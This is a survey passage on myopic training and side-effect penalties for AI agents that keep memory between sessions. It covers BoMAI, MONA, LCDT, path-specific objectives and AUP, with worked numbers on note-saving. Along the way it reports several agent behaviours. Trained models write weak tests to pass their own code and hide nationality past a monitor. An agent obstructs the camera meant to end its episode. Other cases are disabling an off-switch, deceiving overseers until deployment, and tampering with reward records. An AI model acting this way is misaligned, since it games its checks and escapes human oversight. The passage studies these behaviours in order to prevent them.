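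Another of their experiments shows that an agent can remember earlier episodes without caring about later ones. The network plays a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of paying out, and every play is an episode. One of the comparison methods, called greedy, always picks the machine with the best record so far. Its estimates start with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss per machine, which suits the way the researchers chose the probabilities, so it maximises the expected reward of the current play. Greedy therefore has a complete memory but ignores how its choice affects later plays. The table gives the average total reward with 50 machines.

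| Plays | Random choice | Greedy | RL² | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 438.9 | 463.7 |

The greedy method benefits from everything it has learned, but it never tries a machine just to find out how good it is. In 500 plays, it earns 8% less than RL² and 13% less than the Gittins index, a human-designed method that takes the value of exploring into account.

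### A myopic agent with a complete memory

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a design that combines a complete memory with a one-episode objective to keep a very capable agent from seeking power. Like AIXI, BoMAI is an ideal that no real computer could run. In the design, its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

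At step j of episode i, BoMAI values a policy by

V = E[r_(i,j) + r_(i,j+1) + … + r_(i,m−1) | h]

where m is the number of steps in an episode and h is the agent's entire history. The sum stops at the end of episode i, but h goes back to the first step of the first episode. BoMAI can therefore use everything it has learned to earn reward in the current episode.

BoMAI's actions can still affect later episodes. The operator might leave, act on BoMAI's advice and change the world before returning. But the rewards for the earlier episode are settled by then, so BoMAI gains nothing in that episode from changing the outside world. BoMAI could also leave itself a note for the next episode, because everything it prints goes into its history, but the note would likewise not increase its reward in the current one.

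On its own, this objective would lead to too little exploration, as with the greedy slot-machine player. Cohen and colleagues therefore have a human mentor choose all the actions in some episodes. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to how much information BoMAI expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1. They prove that this probability falls towards zero over time and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities it considers. The complete design therefore does invest in later episodes, but by a fixed rule and not by maximising reward.

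Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in the argument. After an episode, its rewards exist as records in the computer's memory, and BoMAI might suppose that its real reward is whatever those records end up containing. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later alters them. If nobody has ever tampered with the records, BoMAI's experience fits this hypothesis as well as the correct one. For an agent that believes the hypothesis, an episode has not really ended while its rewards can still change.

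To solve this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little working memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, ten extra cells make this weight about a thousand times smaller. They assume that an accurate model needs more cells if it also tracks how the outside world affects the current rewards. Given this, they prove that the probability of BoMAI eventually settling on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Their evidence for the assumption is thin. They report that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard.

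### Counting only the first session

BoMAI is myopic because its objective leaves out later rewards. The two-session example shows that this kind of myopia doesn't depend on whether the memory belongs to the agent or its environment. Saving the note lowers the reward for session 1 by 0.1 whether we treat the decision D1 as changing a file in the world or as selecting the policy that will act in session 2. An assistant that maximises U1 therefore doesn't save the note either way.

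The framings also agree if session 2 counts for something. If the objective gives U2 a weight w, saving is worth −0.1 + 0.9w and not saving is worth 0.5w, so saving is better when w is above 0.25. Someone might object that, in the agent framing, the note creates a new agent whose reward is no concern of the first one. But the objective is a sum of rewards, and it doesn't matter which agent receives them. (It would matter if myopia meant a limit on what an agent may influence, because the framings disagree about whether the note is outside the agent.)

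A myopic assistant may still save many notes. If saving notes didn't lower the reward for session 1, that reward would be 0 whether or not the assistant saved any, and training on it would neither encourage nor discourage saving. If users asked the assistant to remember things and rated session 1 higher when it did, training on session 1 alone would teach it to save.

### Learners that were supposed to be myopic

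A learner trained on a myopic objective isn't necessarily myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed a small test of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. At every step, a learner chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
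| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so only immediate reward should count. Each step is then its own episode, and a myopic learner should always defect. The learner can't observe its previous choice, so that choice acts like a one-bit memory that the learner can write to but not read.

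Learners trained with plain Reinforce passed the test, almost never preferring cooperation. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on immediate reward, but the learners often learned to cooperate when populations were large and replacement was frequent. A learner that regularly cooperates benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it can score higher when the software compares learners.

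This happened even when the software replaced learners after every step, too soon for them to benefit from cooperating. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the comparison picks up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago. To separate the two explanations, they used Reinforce for the outer selection, based on total reward over several steps. Learners then acted for the future only when the interval was longer than one step.

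Q-learning could fail without any outer selection, and in 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time. It estimates the value of each choice from the average reward that followed, which depends on the learner's habits. The learner mostly defected after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, so cooperation had the higher average. Q-learning always learned to defect unless the researchers gave it an unusual start, with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and its previous choice set to "cooperate". But some of the failures lasted through runs of 50,000 steps.

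A readable memory would probably have prevented the Q-learning failure. If the learner could observe its previous choice, it would keep separate averages for the two rows of the table, and defecting is better in both. So external memory doesn't always make a learner more far-sighted.

Selection among learners is the more realistic worry for an assistant. Suppose customers return every day, each note lasts until the next session, and a company trains several versions of the assistant on the reward from one session at a time. A version that saves notes earns 0.9 per session by reading the previous day's note and loses 0.1 by saving a new one, for a total of 0.8. A version that doesn't save earns 0.5. Training within each session discourages saving, but if the company keeps the version with the highest average reward, it will choose the one that saves.

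To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that what one learner does for later episodes benefits another. If half the versions save notes and the company rotates them among customers, every version finds a note half the time and earns 0.7 from its guesses. Writing a note subtracts 0.1, which leaves the versions that save with 0.6, so the company keeps a version that doesn't save.

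In the tests, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of learners without outer selection. In small populations with very frequent replacement, though, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping didn't help in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable there because the copies of the environment had become too different from one another.

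When a system has a memory store, swapping versions also requires deciding whether the store moves with the version. Leaving it with the customer separates each version from its own notes. If it moves, the version keeps its notes and still benefits from any that are useful with more than one customer. Engineers who think of the store as part of the agent would naturally move it, which would make swapping less effective.

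### The episode that training rewards

Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes two kinds of episode, which differed in these experiments. The intuitive episode is a natural unit, such as a chess game or a conversation, that designers choose to call an episode and reward at the end. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly pressures a model to optimise. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, because no update to the model could have responded to anything later. In RL², a single maze run is the intuitive episode and the trial is the incentivised one.

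The distinction comes from Carlsmith's longer report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether a model might behave well in training to serve goals that extend beyond the incentivised episode. Carlsmith thinks training could produce such goals even without rewarding them. A model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, if pursuing that goal earns it just as many coins within the ten minutes. One reader objects that the concept of an incentivised episode is confused, and that some of what Carlsmith rules out by definition may be rare rather than impossible.

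Carlsmith discusses a version of the cooperation test in which an agent can either take 1 for itself each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. As he understands it, an agent trained with ordinary policy gradients would learn to take the 1, but he isn't sure why. A day that follows cooperation goes better than expected, so the update after that day might reinforce the cooperative policy that led to it.

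With the score-function estimator, training favours taking on average. The gift of 10 arrives whatever the agent does today, so on average it strengthens both of today's choices equally and cancels out, leaving only the extra 1 for taking. If a logistic function of one parameter sets the probability of giving at 0.5, the average gradient for giving is 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25. Single updates are much noisier than this, so an agent could still drift towards giving for a while.

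The same reasoning applies to a store that persists between training episodes. Suppose a company treats each customer session as an episode, rewards the assistant at the end, and keeps the assistant's notes for later sessions. Notes from earlier sessions raise the reward in session 2 regardless of what the assistant writes during session 2. On average, updates therefore teach the assistant to use notes but not to write them, just as they do when engineers cut the gradient between sessions. The incentivised episode is still one session, even though the store connects it to the next.

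Other parts of the training process can lengthen the episode. The company might use an estimate of future reward that extends past the end of a session, or choose between versions of the agent by customer satisfaction after a month. Researchers also tend to drop training methods that produce disappointing assistants. This is another kind of selection, but Carlsmith expects it to be weak compared with gradient descent.

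He recommends studying the training process in detail and running experiments. Engineers could train one copy of the assistant with its memory store reset after every session and another with the store left in place, giving both a small penalty for each note they write. If the incentivised episode is one session, both copies should gradually stop saving notes. If only the second copy keeps saving them, something in the training is probably rewarding it for how later sessions go.

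### Approval in place of later reward

An assistant that never saves notes isn't very useful, but a longer episode gives it more room for plans that nobody intended. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) as a way to keep training myopic while still getting far-sighted behaviour. At each step, an overseer predicts how useful the agent's action will be later, and training adds this approval to the immediate reward.

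Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …

whereas MONA maximises only

r^I_i + r^A_i

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval. In the two-session example, an overseer who reads the note about Acme might judge it worth 0.4. Saving the note would then earn −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 in session 1, so the assistant would save it. Any approval above 0.1 would be enough. The incentivised episode is still one session, because Carlsmith's definition doesn't count consequences that somebody has only predicted.

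Farquhar and colleagues describe the effect using control incentives, which an agent has on a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. They prove that a MONA agent has control incentives on the state its action immediately produces and on that step's reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinarily trained agent also has them on all later states and rewards. A MONA-trained assistant would therefore have a reason to influence how a note looks to the overseer, but not what the note does in session 2. The proof depends only on the paths from an action to the rewards that count, so it holds whether those paths pass through a file or a modified agent.

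The researchers compared the two kinds of training by applying each to the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks. Each task had two steps, and the model's output from the first became part of its input for the second. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. In the other, it summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve the loan from the summary alone, much as a coding agent works from a compacted context. Both kinds of training used the same rewards, but only one counted the second step's reward towards the first output.

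With ordinary training, the model learned to use its first output to raise the second step's score in ways the researchers didn't want. It wrote correct but overly simple tests, and its code passed them while doing worse on a separate set of better tests. Its loan summaries were supposed to leave out nationality, but they passed on information about it without triggering a monitor. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the model's decisions changed. With MONA, the code did better on the separate tests and the loan decisions didn't depend on nationality. These results held across ten training runs per method for programming and five for loans.

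In a third experiment, an agent in a grid world earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. It could get extra reward by first obstructing the camera that was meant to end the episode. An agent optimising one step at a time didn't learn to do this, but agents with longer horizons did. When the approval was noisy, the one-step agent completed the task less consistently than agents with longer horizons.

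The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the decisions that a frozen model made from the summaries. The summaries began to pass on nationality again, even though training was still myopic. For the same reason, engineers who scored an assistant's notes by how well a frozen copy did with them would bring U2 back into the reward for writing. (CompactionRL does something similar on purpose when it trains summaries on the final result of a task.)

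MONA almost always gets less measured reward than ordinary training. In the loan task, nationality matched the correct decision 100% of the time and the applicant's cash flow only 70%, so a model that ignored nationality had to score lower. In the programming task, the lower measured reward came with better code. A more serious drawback is that MONA won't teach a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. An assistant trained this way might never learn to write terse notes that work well for it but look unhelpful to a person.

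How much performance MONA gives up depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn. If the approval instead equals the future reward an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. They intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and don't recommend it for current systems, where they expect monitoring to catch most problems.

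Two steps is far fewer than the 170 turns of Composer's Doom task, so it is unclear how well these results extend to agents that write and reread notes for hours. Engineers could also let the agent optimise over a few steps before the approval takes over, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the effect of a longer horizon is hard to predict. They describe a simple problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

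MONA also only removes an incentive for the behaviour and doesn't prevent it, since a model may have picked it up earlier or may stumble on it. If a model already leaves notes for later sessions, myopic training will discourage this only if writing them lowers the model's immediate reward or approval.

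## Agents meant not to influence other agents or leave side effects

While a myopic objective limits how far ahead an agent has reason to look, other proposals limit which parts of the world it has reason to affect, or penalize it for affecting them. These proposals require someone to specify what counts as an agent or as the environment, and what to protect, so counting a memory store as part of the agent or part of the environment can change what an assistant does.

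These proposals mostly don't shrink the agent's sphere of influence. In the two-session example, the agent framing counts the file as part of the assistant, but the assistant still affects the reward for session 2, which is outside it. Moving the boundary therefore doesn't confine the assistant to session 1. A developer could confine it by removing write access or clearing the store between sessions. Otherwise, an assistant that isn't optimizing for session 2 can still change it a great deal by accident.

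The works that make these proposals don't apply them to notes left for a later session, so the figures for notes below are new calculations. They use the made-up numbers from the two-session example and a few more made-up numbers.

### Cutting the links to other decisions

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a variant called Lonely CDT (LCDT). Before choosing, an LCDT agent cuts the last link in every path in its causal graph from its decision to any other decision, including its own future ones. It then treats those decisions as independent of what it does now, and predicts them by averaging over a fixed prior on its current choice.

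LCDT is meant to prevent deception. In one test problem, an agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer checks its actions, or already deployed. Defecting earns 1 in training and ends the run, but it earns 4 after deployment. An ordinary agent has some reason to cooperate, because cooperating in training gets it to deployment. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer, so it always defects, and its developers find out during training. The agent ignores its influence on others only while choosing an action, and at other times it can learn accurately how its actions affect them.

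In the two-session graph, the rule cuts the link from the note M to the later guess D2. Suppose the assistant's prior probability of saving the note is 0.5. It then expects the later guess to be right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, whether or not it saves the note now. Saving has an expected value of −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6, and not saving has an expected value of 0.7. Saving is lower by 0.1 under any prior.

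The result is the same whether the file counts as part of the agent or part of its environment. If it is part of the agent, writing the note changes the later agent directly, so the rule cuts the link from D1 to D2 instead, and saving is again worth −0.1. Shimi and Hubinger reach a similar conclusion about explicit self-modification. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in it, so they expect the agent to do nothing, since that takes the least effort.

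Saving is worth +0.3 if the graph treats both sessions as one decision by one decision-maker. For example, the assistant might decide once, at the start, to save the preference and then follow the note. That leaves no later decision for the rule to cut off. Having the same assistant handle both sessions isn't enough, because the rule also cuts links to an agent's own future decisions.

This approach works only if the graph labels the right things as decisions. Shimi and Hubinger warn that their guarantees no longer hold if an agent models a person as machinery in which no single part is an agent. Similarly, an assistant that modelled session 2 as arithmetic on a server would value saving at +0.3. One commenter imagines an agent reasoning that it could never influence its future self, but that changing a few logic gates in a processor would get it what it wants. The causal-adaptation test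 could supply the labels, though they would still depend on which variables the graph includes.

### Effects that bypass the later agent

Whether the file counts as part of the agent or the environment matters when the note has effects that don't pass through an agent. Suppose the company's invoicing software, a fixed program, also reads the file, and sending invoices by the right channel adds 0.2 to the total. If the file is in the environment, no decision lies between the note and the invoices, so an LCDT assistant counts the 0.2 and saving is worth +0.1. If the graph treats the file as part of the later agent, the rule cuts the link into the file. The assistant then ignores the note's effect on the invoices as well as on the guess, and saving is worth −0.1.

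Joe Collman raises a related problem in the comments on the post. An LCDT agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes that its future self will act the same way regardless. Two graphs of the same computer can lead the agent to different choices. If the graph goes straight from the deletion to the available space, deleting looks useful. If it goes through the memory that the future self takes up, deleting looks pointless, because the agent assumes that this amount can't change.

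Hubinger replies that an agent with this flaw would delete itself in training, where its developers could see and correct the problem. The same flaw might lead an assistant to wipe every customer's notes if freeing space earned it 0.01, because the loss of 0.4 per customer comes only through later decisions.

### Reading notes and writing them

An LCDT agent can still use notes in its memory, because the rule cuts only the links that lead away from the current decision. In session 2, the assistant can read a note about Acme and act on it as usual, but it would have had no reason to write the note itself. Notes from a user or a background process would still help it.

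A coding agent would have the same trouble with context compaction, since a summary is useful only for the later decisions it informs. The problem gets worse if each step of reasoning counts as a decision. One commenter worries that such an agent would not gather background knowledge or think a problem through.

Rewarding the assistant for good notes doesn't help if the reward comes from a person. A customer's rating and an overseer's approval both depend on someone else's decision, so an LCDT agent assumes it can't affect either. An approval of 0.4, which was enough to make a MONA-trained assistant save the note, would make no difference to an LCDT agent. The same approval could work if it came from a program that the graph doesn't label as an agent.

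LCDT allows some long plans. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that starts building a paperclip factory because its prior says that its later self will probably continue the work. The half-built factory makes the later work more productive without changing anyone's decision. Similarly, an assistant that expects the next session to press the "contact customer" button anyway could set the company's phone system to contact Acme by email. It would still have no reason to leave information for that session.

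Shimi and Hubinger accept that an LCDT agent would have no reason even to ask a person to open a door. They intend LCDT mainly for imitation, where the agent earns reward by matching what another system would do. If a careful human assistant would save the note three times out of four, the agent is more likely to match by saving it, and no other decision comes between that choice and the reward. The agent would then write useful notes because the human it imitates had the foresight to write them.

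Imitation may bring the problem back in another form. Collman points out that predicting a complicated system may require a simulation with agents inside it. An LCDT agent would assume it couldn't change those agents' output, so it might run the simulation badly. Hubinger calls this a real concern.

### Making the store a protected part of the state

LCDT protects decisions, whereas Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a method that lets designers protect any part of the state. They call a part of the state delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The method removes the agent's incentive to use the delicate part as a means to an end.

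Let Z be the delicate state and ā a default action. The agent values an action a by

U(a, Z_ā)

This is the total reward that a would bring if Z took the values it would have had under ā. The agent gets no credit for changing Z, because the calculation always uses those values.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent could push the person into a river, and an ordinary agent does. If the person's position is delicate, the agent evaluates the short way as though the person were still there, so it takes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It still responds to the delicate state, but has no incentive to change it.

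To apply this to the note, we can treat M as the delicate state and "don't save" as the default action. The assistant evaluates both choices as if the store had no note, so it expects 0.5 from session 2 either way, and saving comes out 0.1 worse than not saving. Making "save" the default would raise both totals by 0.4 and leave the difference unchanged. In session 2 the assistant would still use any note it found, just as the agent used the short way once that way was clear.

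Whether the store belongs to the agent or its environment doesn't matter, because the designers name M directly. However, protecting the store doesn't protect session 2 from other influences. Suppose the assistant could leave session 2 a calendar reminder that works as well as the note but carries a penalty of 0.2. The table compares the value of each action under the two methods.

| Action | LCDT, file in the environment | LCDT, file part of the later agent | Path-specific objective with M protected |
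|---|---|---|---|
| Save a note that only session 2 reads | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Save a note that invoicing software also reads | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Set a calendar reminder | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

An assistant with a protected store would therefore switch to the calendar, even though the calendar costs more. Designers would have to protect every place where the assistant could leave a message, and a coding agent can leave one in almost any file it edits.

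Estimating Z_ā can also be hard. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone generally can't identify these effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Estimation should be easier for a memory store than for a person's beliefs, because software can copy the store and run session 2 from the version without the new note.

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that accidental changes are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. It slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Memory stores may not be stable either. SE-Agent's saved coding strategies apparently made it much less likely to refuse harmful requests, although nothing in its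 task rewarded that.

### Charging for side effects

Side-effect penalties apply whatever the agent's motive. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe them in the general form

reward − β × d(s; s′)

where s is the state after the agent acts, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that aren't its doing, such as a customer eating sushi from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, it may rescue a vase for a reward and then put it back where it will break. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems in their tests by asking what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at this step only.

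The simplest penalty applies to any change in the environment's state. Suppose the penalty is 0.5. If the file is in the environment, saving the note changes that state, so the value of saving falls from +0.3 to −0.2. If the file is part of the agent, saving leaves the environment unchanged immediately after the write, so the value stays at +0.3. Engineers who classify a store as part of the agent would therefore let the assistant put anything in it without penalty, including a copy of every customer record.

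Relative reachability charges only for states that have become harder to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers every state x in the set S, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. With discounting, R is slightly lower for a state that takes one more step to reach, while without discounting it depends only on whether the agent can get there. The penalty grows with the damage, so it is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

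To apply this to the file, suppose it can be in two states, empty or holding the note. If the assistant can delete the note, both states remain reachable, and without discounting the penalty is zero. With a discount of 0.9 per step, getting back to the empty file has R = 0.9 instead of 1, and averaging over the two states gives a penalty of 0.05. If the note is permanent, the empty state becomes unreachable and the penalty is 0.5. All three figures become zero if the file is part of the agent. (In Anthropic's shared stores, deleting a note wouldn't fully restore the earlier state at once, because the version history would still contain it.)

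### A penalty on changed ability

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what the agent is able to achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R_i. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

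penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward is then its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty/scale, where the scale can be the sum of the values for doing nothing. The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what the designers want. In small grid worlds, as few as five random ones prevented side effects, apparently because many goals depend on the same abilities.

In the note example, suppose the only auxiliary reward is for a correct guess in session 2. Saving the note raises the assistant's expected success from 0.5 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.4, or 0.8 after dividing by the scale of 0.5. If we count only the penalty for writing the note, saving is worth 0.3 − 0.8λ, which is negative when λ is above 0.375. The default λ in Turner and colleagues' experiments was 0.67. The penalty is the same whether the file belongs to the agent or to its environment, because in both cases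 the model and the file together can do more than before.

This calculation departs from the original definition, which assumes that the agent sees the full state. An agent that could see Acme's preference directly would guess right without the note, so the note would not change what it could achieve and would incur no penalty. To penalize notes, we have to measure what the assistant can achieve with the information it receives. Turner and colleagues only speculate about how their method would work in partially observable environments.

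The penalty also depends on how many steps the comparison covers. If the assistant could save the note on its next turn, doing nothing now would barely reduce its ability, so a one-step comparison would give almost no penalty. Turner and colleagues found the same weakness with an off-switch that the agent could disable either now or one step later. They corrected it by comparing what follows if the agent keeps doing nothing for several steps. For the note, that comparison would have to run to the end of session 1 to give the full penalty of 0.4.

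AUP penalises an assistant for gaining abilities as well as losing them, because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. In the off-switch test, an agent using a version of AUP that penalised only decreases in ability disabled the switch, while one using the full planning version left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising increases can also discourage useful changes, and writing a customer note is one such change.

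If the penalty covered only decreases, the assistant would receive no penalty for saving the note and a penalty of 0.4, before scaling, for deleting it. Unlike LCDT, this would discourage the assistant from wiping its customers' notes to free disk space. But it would also let the assistant leave notes on how to avoid being shut down.

The penalty's strength, λ, therefore matters a great deal, and designers have usually had to fix it in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ during use, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. With a memory store, an undesirable outcome may appear many sessions after the write that caused it, so developers would need to trace it to that write before they could tell whether λ had been too low.
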